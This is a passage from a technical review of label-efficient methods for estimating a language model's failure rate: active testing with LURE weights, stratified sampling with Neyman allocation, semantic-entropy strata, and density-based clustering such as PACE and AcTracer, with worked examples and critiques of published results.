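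Berrada and colleagues used 50 examples for most tasks and 5 for the hardest. An evaluator who could label only 200 prompts and had no other labelled data would have to use a quarter of those labels for 50 examples. When the target model didn't use the examples, they adjusted the comparison with random sampling to account for the examples.

The target models were the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, with and without examples in their prompts. The five tasks all had fixed answers: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and of financial news, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, detecting hate speech, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark.

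Active testing lowered the error by a median of 32% across the four tasks other than MMLU, four Llama targets, two Llama surrogates and every budget up to 400 labels. The reduction was typically 25% to 50%, and the largest was about 80%.

These percentages refer to squared error, so a 32% reduction means the error itself was about 18% smaller, and random sampling would need roughly 47% more labels to match it. The percentages are also based on the median over repeated runs, which is not very sensitive to occasional large errors. Reweighted estimates tend to go wrong through such errors, which occur when one heavily weighted item throws the estimate far off.

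Most importantly, the 32% is for log loss, and Berrada and colleagues did not estimate a failure rate in these experiments. If their selection rule were applied to pass/fail verdicts, it would be the proportional one, which does no better than random sampling.

The results also varied a lot between targets. For target models with examples in their prompts, the median squared error at 200 labels differed from that of random sampling as follows.

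| Task | 7B target, 70B surrogate | 70B target, 7B surrogate | 70B target, 70B surrogate | 70B target, Gemma 3 4B surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | −68% | −45% | −52% | −47% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | −25% | −16% | +126% | 0% |
| Subjectivity | −66% | +20% | −20% | −12% |
| Hate speech | −38% | +18% | +5% | −7% |
| MMLU | −54% | +31% | +12% | −7% |

With a small target and a large surrogate, active testing beat random sampling on every task. With the strongest target, it clearly helped on financial news, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Gains were often larger for targets given no examples. For the 70B model without examples, the 70B surrogate cut the squared error by 59% to 75% on the first three tasks. But that target was right only 26% of the time on financial news, while the surrogate was right 94% of the time, which made the target's mistakes easy to predict.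 Someone testing a state-of-the-art model may have no stronger model available to predict its mistakes.

On MMLU, Gemma 3 4B was the only one of the three surrogates that didn't make the estimates for the 70B target worse, even though the target is more than 17 times its size. Berrada and colleagues attribute this to Gemma coming from a different model family, which is consistent with the random forest result in the earlier image experiments.

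They describe the weaker cases as "graceful failures" because the estimates stay close to those from random sampling. That description fits most of the cases but not quite all, since a squared error 31% above that of random sampling means that 200 chosen labels give an estimate only as accurate as about 152 random ones would.

They also tried a version that chooses prompts without using the target's answers. It draws the prompts on which the surrogate is most uncertain, and it still worked well for the 70B target. This would be useful if responses are expensive, because the evaluator would generate 200 of them instead of 10,000.

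### When the labels are wrong

The worst result in the table is the 126% increase on film reviews, where the 70B model was both target and surrogate. The smaller surrogate had worked on the same task and target, so the larger surrogate's lack of ability can't explain the increase.

Berrada and colleagues traced the problem to errors in the dataset. They looked at the reviews on which the target had a very high log loss, which means it was confident in an answer that didn't match the reference label. The reference label was wrong for 75% of the 45 reviews with a loss above 5, and for 67% of the 136 with a loss above 3. Removing the 45 reduced the problem, and removing all 136 solved it.

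When a review is clearly positive, a strong surrogate and a strong target both classify it as positive, so its expected loss is very small and it gets the lowest allowed chance of selection. If the reference label is "negative", the actual loss is very large. The 136 reviews made up only 1.4% of the pool but accounted for more than a fifth of the target's total loss. Most runs miss nearly all of them and give an estimate that is too low. If a run does select one, its estimate can be far too high. For example, a loss of 5 with a weight of 10 adds 0.25 to the estimate, when the true average loss is 0.18. The smaller surrogate's predictions were less confident, so these reviews had a better chance of selection.

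A second failure, on the subjectivity task, had a different cause. The 7B surrogate did no better than random sampling for the 70B target, even after items with high losses were removed, because its scores had almost no correlation with the actual losses (−0.03). On film reviews, the 70B surrogate's scores correlated more strongly with the losses than the 7B surrogate's did (0.29 against 0.22), yet its estimates were much worse. Checking the correlation is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't reveal when the surrogate has badly underestimated the losses on a few items.

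Reweighting can magnify labelling errors. In a random sample of 200 prompts, marking one good response as a failure adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. If that prompt had a tenth of the usual chance of selection, the same mistake adds 5 points. It therefore seems worth getting a second opinion on any failure with a large weight before reporting the estimate. The evaluator should also recheck passes with large weights, because a missed failure matters just as much and rechecking only failures would push the estimate down.

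### Turning questions into true/false statements

Classification tasks have a fixed list of answers, which makes a model's uncertainty easy to compare across prompts. *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) tries to extend the method to question answering, where the options change from one question to the next. Despite its title, the paper tests the method on multiple-choice questions and leaves open-ended answers to future work.

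For each question, they take the option that the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, rates second most likely and have GPT-4o turn it into a statement. The target model then judges whether the statement is true or false, and they use its probabilities for those two answers to choose which questions to label. They chose the second most likely option because it exposes the ambiguity that is hardest for the model. Using the most likely option instead made the scores much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on a set of school science questions.

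The best scoring rule reduced the geometric mean error over three datasets by about 40% relative to random sampling. Error here means the area under the curve of squared error as the budget rises from 5% to 50% of the pool. The reduction was 53% on questions about biomedical abstracts and 33% on both medical exam and school science questions.

The results warrant caution, partly because they average only 10 runs. With so few runs, the mean squared error at any given budget is uncertain by about 45%, which is larger than the reported improvement. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues also compared nine selection rules, and seven of them did worse than random sampling overall, including the obvious rule of picking the questions on which the model is least certain. The lowest budget they tested was 5% of the pool, compared with 2% in the running example.

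The paper's description of the winning rule doesn't seem to match its formula. The paper describes the rule as giving less weight to questions on which the model is deceptively confident. But the formula gives a score of 0.69 when the model is split evenly between true and false, and 2.31 when it is 99% sure, so drawing in proportion to the score would favour the confident answers. That might be why the rule works, since overconfident mistakes ruined the estimates for naive Bayes and on film reviews, and this rule doesn't undersample them.

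A larger problem is that the conversion seems to change the quantity being estimated, from the target's error rate on the original questions to its error rate on the true/false statements. Random sampling doesn't use the scores, yet its error on the biomedical questions was 0.0034 with the conversion and 0.0129 without it. The target's accuracy was 59% on the medical exam questions and 64% on the statements made from them, and for school science it was 80% and 74%. An evaluator could therefore estimate accuracy on the statements very precisely and still be 5 or 6 points away from accuracy on the original questions.

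This problem seems avoidable, because LURE needs only a verdict and a selection probability for each prompt, and neither requires a fixed list of answers. An evaluator could use the true/false statements to produce risk scores, draw prompts with the square-root rule, and then have people judge the original responses. None of these studies has tested that combination on an LLM's failure rate.

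## The case for stratifying by predicted difficulty

Under the square-root rule, high-risk prompts get 62 of the 200 labels on average, but a single draw could easily include 55 or 69 high-risk prompts. This variation adds avoidable noise to the estimate, because the evaluator already knows that a tenth of the pool is high-risk. *Stratified sampling* removes it by fixing the number of labels for each group in advance.

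### How a stratified estimate works

The evaluator sorts the pool by risk score and cuts it into strata, such as the 1,000 high-risk prompts and the other 9,000. They label a simple random sample from each stratum, then average the strata's failure rates, weighting each rate by the stratum's share of the pool:

p̂ = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂ + … + W_H p̂_H

Here W_h is stratum h's share of the pool, and p̂_h is the share of its labelled prompts that failed. If 17 of the 54 labelled prompts in the high-risk stratum and 3 of the 146 in the other stratum failed, the estimate is 0.1 × 31.5% + 0.9 × 2.1%, or 5.0%.

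### What the strata remove from the error

The variance of the pass/fail verdicts in the pool splits exactly into two parts:

p(1 − p) = sum of W_h p_h(1 − p_h) + sum of W_h (p_h − p)²

The *within-strata* part measures how unpredictable failure is among prompts with similar scores. The *between-strata* part measures how far the strata's failure rates are from the overall rate. In the running example, the total of 0.0475 splits into 0.0394 within and 0.0081 between.

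A simple random sample has error from both parts. It contains 20 high-risk prompts on average, but it could easily contain 16 or 24, and each extra one in place of a low-risk prompt raises the estimate by 0.15 percentage points on average. *Proportional allocation* gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size, which here means exactly 20 and 180. The sample then always has the same mix as the pool, so only the within-strata part remains:

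variance = (sum of W_h p_h(1 − p_h)) / n

Stratifying lowers the standard error from 1.54 to 1.40 percentage points, as if the evaluator had labelled 241 random prompts instead of 200. Every prompt still has a 2% chance of selection, so the estimate is the unweighted share of failures in the sample, and the labels are still easy to reuse for other questions.

### Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation still spends 180 labels on prompts that nearly always pass. For any fixed numbers of labels n_h, the variance of the estimate is

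variance = sum of W_h² S_h² / n_h

where S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) is the standard deviation of failure within the stratum. (This leaves out the finite-pool correction, which is small here.) Adding one label to stratum h lowers the variance by

W_h² S_h² / (n_h(n_h + 1))

With 20 and 180 labels, an extra label lowers the variance more than ten times as much in the high-risk group as in the rest. The evaluator should therefore keep moving labels into the high-risk group until an extra label is worth the same in both. Since n_h(n_h + 1) is close to n_h², this happens when

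n_h ∝ W_h S_h

This is *Neyman allocation*, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that assigning labels one at a time, each to the stratum where it helps most, gives the best whole-number allocation at every budget.

In the running example, W_h S_h is 0.1 × 0.466 for the high-risk group and 0.9 × 0.14 for the rest, which gives the 54/146 split.

| Allocation | Labels, high-risk / rest | Standard error | Random labels for the same precision |
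|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 20 / 180 on average | 1.54 points | 200 |
| Proportional | 20 / 180 | 1.40 points | 241 |
| Equal | 100 / 100 | 1.34 points | 263 |
| Neyman | 54 / 146 | 1.22 points | 319 |

Neyman allocation gives an estimate with 37% lower variance than random sampling. Fixing each group's share of the sample accounts for 17 percentage points of this reduction, and moving labels to the high-risk group accounts for the other 20.

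As failures become rarer, more of the benefit of stratifying comes from Neyman allocation. If both groups failed a tenth as often, at 3.2% and 0.2%, proportional allocation would reduce the variance by less than 2%, while Neyman allocation would still reduce it by a third.

### Where to cut the pool

Proportional allocation works best when prompts in the same stratum have similar chances of failure. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), Fogliato, Patil and colleagues therefore formed strata by running k-means clustering on the predicted failure rates. If the predictions are accurate, the best strata minimise the squared distance between each prediction and its stratum's average, which is the quantity k-means tries to minimise.

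One experiment used ten such strata to evaluate CLIP, an image classifier, with a larger version of CLIP as the surrogate. Compared with random sampling, the reduction in labels needed ranged from none on one dataset to about tenfold on another. Strata built from the predictions usually did better than strata built from image embeddings.

Adding strata doesn't always improve the estimate, because each stratum needs labels. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 100 labels had to cover 40 strata, and 30 of these got only two labels each. Halving the number of strata gave more accurate estimates.

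### When the scores are wrong

As with reweighting, a bad risk score doesn't bias a stratified estimate. Every prompt in a stratum has the same chance of selection, so the sample's failure rate is right on average for that stratum. The strata's sizes are known exactly, so the average of these rates, weighted by stratum size, is also right on average for the whole pool. Liu and colleagues prove this for any division of the pool and any allocation with at least one label per stratum, provided that the draws within each stratum are random and the evaluator sets the allocation before seeing any verdicts.

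In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this using the confidence that models report in their own answers, a score known to be unreliable. Most of the models were overconfident, but the estimates of GPT-5.5's accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, which was 80.5%, had almost no bias over 5,000 simulated samples. With 200 labels and proportional allocation, the typical error was 2.46 points, while the formula gives about 2.8 for random sampling.

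Knowing the true spread in every stratum would have reduced this only to 2.41. Giving every stratum the same number of labels raised it to 4.56, because a few strata held most of the questions and got too few labels. Equal allocation does well in the running example but isn't guaranteed to match random sampling. It also increased the variance on one of Kumar and Raj's three datasets, for most ways of forming the strata.

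Proportional allocation is safer. If the risk score is useless and both groups fail 5% of the time, its standard error is 1.54 points, the same as for random sampling, while the 54/146 split would give 1.65 points. With very small strata, proportional allocation can be slightly worse than random sampling.

Overconfident scores are more dangerous under Neyman allocation, because a predicted failure rate near zero implies a spread near zero. In the following table, the low-risk group's true failure rate is 2%, but the evaluator allocates labels using a lower prediction.

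| Predicted rate, low-risk group | Labels, high-risk / rest | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (correct) | 54 / 146 | 1.22 points |
| 0.1% | 124 / 76 | 1.50 points |
| 0.01% | 168 / 32 | 2.26 points |

Proportional allocation gives 1.40 points in all three cases, because it uses the scores only to form the strata.

Liu, Zou and colleagues tested stratification on 19 real question-answering systems, counting an answer as a failure if its cited evidence didn't support it. For each system, they formed ten strata from an automatic score and simulated getting human labels for 250 of 1,000 answers. For most of the systems, the mean squared error of random sampling was between 1.5 and 3 times that of stratified sampling with proportional allocation.

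They then allocated labels among the strata using the spread implied by the scores. This lowered the error further for 13 systems and raised it for 6, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. For the system with the largest increase, only 77% of the answers in the top stratum were supported, but their scores were close to 1, so the rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5.

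Fogliato and colleagues had found the same weakness when evaluating image classifiers: Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than random sampling. It reliably matched or beat random sampling only when they used the larger surrogate and first calibrated its predictions on labelled data. An evaluator with only 200 labels may have no separate labelled data for calibration.

An easier precaution is to make the scores less extreme. Liu, Zou and colleagues flattened the predicted probabilities, for instance from 80% to 67%. This reduced the error in 20 of 27 comparisons, mostly by bringing the allocation closer to proportional. Making the probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26.

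### Learning the spread from the labels

The evaluator can label a small pilot sample from every stratum, estimate the spreads from it, and allocate the remaining labels accordingly, instead of trusting the scores. This works poorly when failures are uncommon. In the running example, there is an 82% chance that 10 pilot labels from the low-risk group will all be passes. The group's estimated spread is then zero, so the other 180 labels all go to the high-risk group. The evaluator finds no low-risk failures and reports a failure rate of about 3.2% instead of 5%.

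Morikawa and colleagues simulated a pool with five strata whose failure rates ran from 2% to 35%, for an overall rate of about 5%. With very small pilots, the two-stage method had between 4 and 38 times the mean squared error of the ideal Neyman allocation. A method that updated its estimates after every label, but always used the latest ones, did worse, with up to 79 times the error of the ideal allocation.

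The paper's method, TS-Neyman, also assigns labels one at a time but allows for uncertainty about the spreads. Before each label, it draws a plausible spread for every stratum at random and picks the stratum where one more label would help most if those spreads were true. A stratum with few labels has a wide range of plausible spreads, so the method can still pick it later. The mean squared error of TS-Neyman stayed within about 15% of the ideal.

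Morikawa and colleagues didn't compare TS-Neyman, the sequential method, with proportional allocation. By the variance formula, proportional allocation is 14% above the ideal for their simulated pool, so TS-Neyman could improve on it only slightly. They also tested a classifier on real online comments, divided by the classifier's confidence into five groups of equal size, which makes equal and proportional allocation the same. With 200 labels, the error under equal allocation was 10% above the ideal, while TS-Neyman roughly matched the ideal.

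Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, take a similar approach. They add a safety margin to each stratum's estimated spread and shrink the margin as the stratum gets more labels. They prove that the extra variance from not knowing the spreads falls roughly as 1/n², while the total variance falls only as 1/n. With enough labels, having to estimate the spreads therefore adds almost nothing to the variance, but the proof doesn't show whether 200 labels are enough.

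Labelling in batches is more practical than waiting for each label before choosing the next prompt. Kumar and Raj started with 5 or 10 labels per stratum and updated the allocation after every small batch. This reduced the variance by 5% to 18% compared with a single pilot.

None of these methods fixes the allocation beforehand, so the usual stratified estimate can become biased. When failures are uncommon, the bias tends to be downwards. A stratum with no failures in the pilot gets few further labels, so its estimate stays too low, while a stratum with unusually many failures gets more labels, which correct its estimate. Liu, Zou and colleagues measured biases of up to 1.8 percentage points when they pooled pilot and later labels. Their pilots used a fifth of the budget, and for all 19 systems the resulting allocations gave larger errors than allocations based on the scores alone.

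### Strata from a surrogate's disagreement

For models that write out their answers, Liu and colleagues compute each prompt's risk score by having a surrogate model answer it ten times. If the ten answers agree, the prompt is probably easy.

Comparing the answers word by word would exaggerate the disagreement. "4 grams" and "4,000 mg" are different strings but the same dose. *Semantic entropy* avoids this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. If P(c) is the share of the answers in group c, then

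semantic entropy = −(sum of P(c) × ln P(c))

It is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.61 if they split seven to three, and 2.30 if they are all different.

Prompts with zero entropy form one stratum, and Liu and colleagues divide the rest into four strata of equal size. To estimate the spread, they use *self-consistency*, which is the share of the ten answers that fall in the largest group. They treat a stratum's average self-consistency, c_h, as if it were the target's success rate, and allocate labels by

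n_h ∝ N_h × (√(c_h(1 − c_h)) + 0.75)

The method samples prompts at random within each stratum and weights the results by stratum size. It needs no training and uses only the surrogate's text output, so the surrogate can be a commercial model whose internal probabilities are hidden.

The method was tested on four benchmarks, with 3,000 simulated samples for each labelling budget. At 70 labels, it reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. The tests also measured how many labels each method needed to reach the same error.

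| Benchmark | Pool size | Surrogate and target | Random labels | Stratified labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 3,000 | Qwen-3.5 4B, 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | 12,032 | Qwen-3.5 2B, 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 4,329 | Qwen-3-VL 2B, 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

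The average saving was 22.9%, which is useful but modest. Achieving it takes extra computation, because a pool of 10,000 prompts requires 100,000 surrogate answers.

A program can extract and check the answers in all four benchmarks, so grouping the surrogate's answers by meaning only required counting how often it gave each one. Liu and colleagues leave open-ended responses, such as medical advice, to future work. Semantic entropy should matter most for those responses, but they are also the hardest to group.

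### How much of the gain comes from the strata alone

The offset of 0.75 is large relative to the square root it is added to, which can't exceed 0.5, so the total always lies between 0.75 and 1.25. A prompt in the most favoured stratum is therefore at most 1.67 times as likely to be labelled as one in the least favoured. In the running example, Neyman allocation makes high-risk prompts 3.3 times as likely to be labelled as the rest. Given the true success rates, Liu and colleagues' rule would assign 26 labels to the high-risk group, compared with 20 under proportional allocation and 54 under Neyman allocation, and the standard error would be 1.32 points.

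The method needs some offset because the estimated spread is 0 in the zero-entropy stratum, where all ten answers agree and self-consistency is therefore 1. Without the offset, this stratum would get only the minimum of one label, even though the target may still fail on some of its prompts.

Liu and colleagues measured the two sources of gain separately on MMLU-Redux, using a 2B surrogate and a 9B target. The results below give the mean squared error as a percentage of random sampling's, averaged over five budgets from 50 to 800 labels.

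| Allocation across the same five strata | Relative mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Their rule, offset 5 | 87.6% |
| Their rule, offset 0.75 | 83.7% |
| Their rule, offset 0.5 | 84.0% |
| Ideal Neyman | 82.8% |

On these figures, the strata alone provide 8.6 of the 16.3 points, or about half of the gain. They may provide more, because an offset of 5 is close to proportional allocation, changing the chance of selection by no more than 10% between strata, yet its error was nearly 4 points lower. Part of that difference is probably chance. At 100 labels, the paper's rule appeared to have a lower error than the ideal allocation (80.7% against 85.7%), which only noise in the simulations could explain. The same noise makes it hard to tell whether five strata (83.7%) are better than three (85.8%) or eight (85.5%).

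The results don't include an offset below 0.5, so they don't show how well self-consistency would work in an undiluted Neyman allocation. Confident scores badly distorted the allocation for some of the 19 question-answering systems, so keeping the tilt mild seems wise. An evaluator who has no evidence about how well the scores predict the spread should probably start with proportional allocation.

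### Why two versions of LURE failed

Before settling on strata, Liu and colleagues tried to extend Berrada and colleagues' method to written answers. They kept the LURE weights and chose questions using the surrogate's entropy, averaged over the tokens of its answers. With 100 labels, the extended method did not beat random sampling on any of the four benchmarks.

They first suspected that the score, token-level entropy, was at fault. It rises when a model could phrase the same answer in several ways, and overconfidence squeezes most of its values into a narrow range near zero. But replacing it with semantic entropy didn't help either, so they concluded that LURE itself was the problem, because a few heavily weighted questions that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be safe can dominate the estimate.

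The film-review results fit this explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the selection rule. The LURE variants appear to draw questions in proportion to the score, which gains nothing over random sampling for right/wrong verdicts, even when the scores are accurate. Semantic entropy adds a further problem because it is exactly zero whenever the surrogate's ten answers agree, which leaves those questions with only the minimum chance of selection that the evaluator sets.

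The comparison is therefore between a strongly tilted weighted draw and a barely tilted stratified one. With the same mild tilt as Liu and colleagues' rule, a weighted draw would have a standard error of 1.43 points in the running example, compared with 1.32 for stratifying and 1.54 for random sampling.

Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of score matters more than LURE. They used LURE with two different scores to test Llama 3.1 8B on news classification, which needs no conversion to true/false statements. Choosing articles by the model's own entropy gave an estimation error about 60% higher than random sampling. A score that combined a second model's predictions with a uniform distribution gave about half the error of random sampling. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were few runs.

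## The case for stratifying by density in embedding space

Stratifying by difficulty requires a risk score, and scores from a surrogate or a model's own confidence can be badly wrong. Density-based methods group prompts by content instead. If similar prompts tend to pass or fail together, a sample with the right share of each kind should give a better estimate than a purely random one.

### From prompts to clusters

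An embedding space places similar texts close together, so two questions about paracetamol doses for children would be near each other, and a question about contract law would be far from both. The *density* at a point is how closely other prompts are packed around it.

HDBSCAN is an algorithm that turns density into groups. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *Practical Accuracy Estimation for Efficient Deep Neural Network Testing*, used it in PACE, a 2020 method for choosing which test inputs to label. It starts from each item's *core distance*, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is small in a crowded region and large in an empty one. The distance between items a and b is then redefined as

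d(a, b) = max{ core(a), core(b), ordinary distance from a to b }

This hardly changes distances within crowded regions, but it pushes isolated items away from everything else. The algorithm links items in order of increasing distance, so small groups form and gradually merge. It drops groups below a minimum size and keeps those that persist over a wide range of distances. These dense groups are the clusters, and items outside them count as *noise*.

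The user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters, but the minimum cluster size limits it. Chen and colleagues used a minimum of 80 items, which would allow at most 125 clusters in a pool of 10,000. HDBSCAN works poorly when the points have many dimensions. If it returned three or fewer clusters, or put more than 80% of the items in one, Chen and colleagues reduced the data to two dimensions and clustered again.

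### What density offers

An evaluator can compute text embeddings from the prompts alone, and so can cluster the prompts before the model has answered any of them. They can then generate 200 responses instead of 10,000, and reuse the clusters for the next model they test.

Density-based methods can also work without the model's confidence, which can be badly misleading. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) divided images of digits into three strata by a classifier's confidence. The most confident 80% of the images got 20% of the labels, and the next 10% and the least confident 10% got 40% each. Compared with random sampling, the variance was 0.20 to 0.38 times as large for classifiers trained on correct labels, but 2.9 to 3.8 times as large for classifiers trained with the labels of two digits swapped.

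The lopsided allocation seems to explain most of this damage. If confidence says nothing about failure, giving 20% of the labels to 80% of the pool multiplies the variance by

0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

which is within the range they measured. Proportional allocation over the same strata would have done about as well as random sampling. The result is therefore a better argument against strong tilts than against confidence scores.

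Stratifying by cluster also ensures that the sample includes unusual prompts, provided at least one prompt from each cluster is labelled. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 prompts form a small cluster about veterinary drugs. A random sample of 200 has a 36% chance of missing that cluster entirely. Including it helps find problems but does little to improve the estimate of the failure rate, because 50 prompts can't change the pool's rate by more than half a percentage point.

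### Three designs with one name

"Density-based" sampling can mean quite different things, and the differences matter for bias.

| Design | How the evaluator chooses prompts | Unbiased? |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws within clusters | A simple random sample from each cluster, weighted by cluster size | Yes |
| Typical items | The most representative prompts in each cluster | No |
| Strata by density score | A simple random sample from each band of the score, weighted by band size | Yes |

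The usual density score is *likelihood-based surprise*, −ln f(x), where f(x) is the estimated density at prompt x. Isolated prompts have higher surprise than prompts in crowded regions. Stratifying by this score can put a medical question and a legal question in the same stratum because both are isolated, whereas clustering would separate them.

### Do similar prompts fail alike?

With proportional allocation and random draws within each cluster, stratifying by cluster removes the between-strata part of the variance, as stratifying by a risk score does. If half the clusters fail at 3% and half at 7%, that part is 0.02², or 0.0004, out of a total of 0.0475. Removing it lowers the variance by 0.8%, about as much as two extra labels would.

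The gain depends on a single number. Let s be the chance that a second prompt from the same cluster fails, given that the first one failed. Then the share of the variance that clustering removes is

(s − p) / (1 − p)

If we draw a prompt at random and then another from its cluster, both fail with probability p × s, which is also the average of p_h² over the pool. The between-strata variance is therefore ps − p², and dividing it by p(1 − p) gives the formula.

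| Failure pattern | s | Variance removed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cluster fails at 5% | 5% | 0% | 1.54 points |
| Half the pool at 3%, half at 7% | 5.8% | 0.8% | 1.53 points |
| A tenth of the pool at 32%, the rest at 2% | 21% | 17% | 1.40 points |
| A twentieth of the pool at 80%, the rest at about 1% | 64% | 62% | 0.95 points |

To halve the variance, s has to be 52.5%, which means that when one prompt fails, its neighbours have to fail more than half the time. This could happen if the model had one specific gap in its knowledge, such as a drug approved last month. It seems much less likely for mistakes in reasoning. Two dosage questions can have nearly identical wording, yet one may need a single multiplication and the other an adjustment for kidney disease.

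Stratifying by topic may reduce variance only slightly, even when accuracy differs widely between topics. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's accuracy on five MMLU-Pro subjects ranged from 37.2% in law to 73.7% in maths. Stratifying the pooled 5,852 questions by subject would reduce the variance of the estimated accuracy by only 8.4%, because most of the variation is between questions on the same subject.

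Software testers have long relied on a similar assumption. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, describe it as the belief that inputs covering the same part of the code either all fail or all pass. They point out that it doesn't hold for neural networks on adversarial inputs, which are altered to cause mistakes. They group a network's mistakes by assuming that similar mistakes have similar causes. This assumption is weaker, because twenty wrong answers about kidney disease may share a cause even if the model answers 200 similar questions correctly.

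### Why typical prompts give a biased estimate

Labelling only the prompts near the centre of each cluster can bias the estimated failure rate. Suppose the inner half of every cluster fails 1% of the time and the outer half 9%, for an overall rate of 5%. An evaluator who labels 200 inner prompts will find about 2 failures and report a rate of 1%. Labelling more inner prompts won't correct the bias. The mean squared error is about 16.5 squared percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a random sample of 200.

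The error bars would also be misleading. For 2 failures in 200 prompts, the exact interval is 0.1% to 3.6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample. No weighting can correct the estimate, just as none can when only the high-risk prompts are labelled.

Failures sometimes lie outside the dense regions of embedding space. *Clotho* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined the *hidden states* of Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt. On a spelling task, the prompts the model got wrong lay away from the dense region of those it got right. The strength of this pattern varied a lot by task, with a separation score of 0.736 for spelling but only 0.101 for repairing JSON, a data format.

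### What to do with the noise points

Noise points need care because the LLM may fail on them at a different rate than on other prompts. PACE gives them 20% of the labels regardless of how many noise points there are, then takes the unweighted average of the results.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 prompts are noise points and fail 24% of the time, while the other 9,500 fail 4% of the time. The true rate is still 5%. If we label 40 noise points and 160 of the other prompts, the sample contains 16 failures on average, so the plain average gives 8%.

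The remedy is to treat the noise points as one more stratum, draw from them at random, and weight the result by their true share of the pool:

0.05 × 24% + 0.95 × 4% = 5%

With these weights, the 40/160 split has a standard error of 1.51 percentage points, the same as proportional allocation with 10 labels on noise points and 190 on the rest. Labelling extra noise points does no harm here as long as the estimate uses the weights.

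An evaluator could also assign each noise point to its nearest cluster. The estimate stays unbiased, but this mixes prompts that may fail at different rates and so loses some of the precision gained by stratifying. Leaving out the noise points would lower the estimate to 4%.

### Early results on image models

Li and colleagues proposed *cross-entropy sampling*, which selects a sample to match the distribution of hidden states in the whole pool. They recorded the outputs of the last hidden layer and divided each neuron's range into 20 sections. The method starts with 30 random inputs. It then draws 300 random groups of five, adds the group that brings the sample closest to the pool, and repeats until the budget runs out.

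In 20 experiments on digits, photographs and driving scenes, stratifying by density gave estimates with 0.38 to 0.71 times the variance of random sampling, so it typically needed about half as many labels. The gain was smallest for the most accurate model, which was right 98.7% of the time. This suggests that the method may help less when failures are rare, as they are for someone measuring a 5% failure rate.

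The method uses the plain average as its estimate. Li and colleagues call this unbiased, but their argument assumes that the sample matches the pool exactly and that the chosen inputs fail as often as similar ones left out. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) later compared eight methods, and cross-entropy sampling was the third worst on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. Its error there was not always lowest at the largest budget of 800 labels. One would expect this from a biased method, but with 30 runs it could also be due to chance.

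PACE came a year after cross-entropy sampling. It picks the most representative items within each cluster, which *LaF* (2022) summarises as selecting data "from the center of each cluster". It also repeatedly picks the noise point farthest from those already chosen. Chen and colleagues tested PACE on 24 pairs of models and test sets, with 50 to 180 labels. Its average error was 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.4 to 4.8 for random sampling, and it beat all the alternatives in 88% of cases.

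These figures overstate PACE's advantage because the methods' errors were measured differently. PACE picks the same items every time, so Chen and colleagues ran it once and recorded the absolute error. For the other methods, they took the root mean squared error over 50 runs. When errors follow a bell curve, the average absolute error is 80% of the root mean squared error. A method no better than random sampling would therefore look 20% better on average, and would have the smaller recorded error about 68% of the time. This difference can't explain all of the reported 51% improvement, but a fair comparison would give a figure closer to 39%.

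The single run also doesn't show how much the error depends on luck. When PACE estimated one model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, its error was 0.1 points with 70 labels but 2.3 points with 110, the same as random sampling's typical error with 110 labels.

### Clustering an LLM's hidden states

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *AcTracer*, brought the idea to LLMs. They take the hidden states from a middle layer just before the model writes its first word, reduce their dimensions, and divide the prompts into clusters of equal size. These are not density clusters, since equal sizes force the method to cut through crowded regions and leave no noise points. After two labels per cluster, the next label goes to the cluster with the highest value of

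(w_k / T_k) × (σ_k + 2β/√T_k)

where w_k is the cluster's size, T_k its number of labels so far and σ_k its estimated spread. The last term is a safety margin for clusters with few labels.

With 200 labels, β is about 5. After 10 labels in a cluster, the margin is therefore about 3.1, while the spread of pass/fail results can't exceed about 0.5. Because the margin is so much larger than the spread, each cluster gets nearly the same number of labels. This is safe, but the adaptive rule improves little on proportional allocation.

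Within a cluster, AcTracer picks the prompt that brings the labelled sample's confidence scores closest to those of the whole cluster. Because this choice isn't random, the estimate isn't guaranteed to be unbiased. AcTracer also needs the model's hidden states and its confidence in every response, so it loses the main advantages of clustering prompts by their text.

Huang and colleagues tested five models on question answering, maths, exams and programming. AcTracer had the lowest error of the six methods tested in 26 of 32 settings, but simple random sampling wasn't among them, so the results don't show how many labels AcTracer would save compared with random sampling. PACE was less accurate than strata based on the model's confidence in 27 of the 32 settings, and on one set of programming problems its error was seven times AcTracer's.

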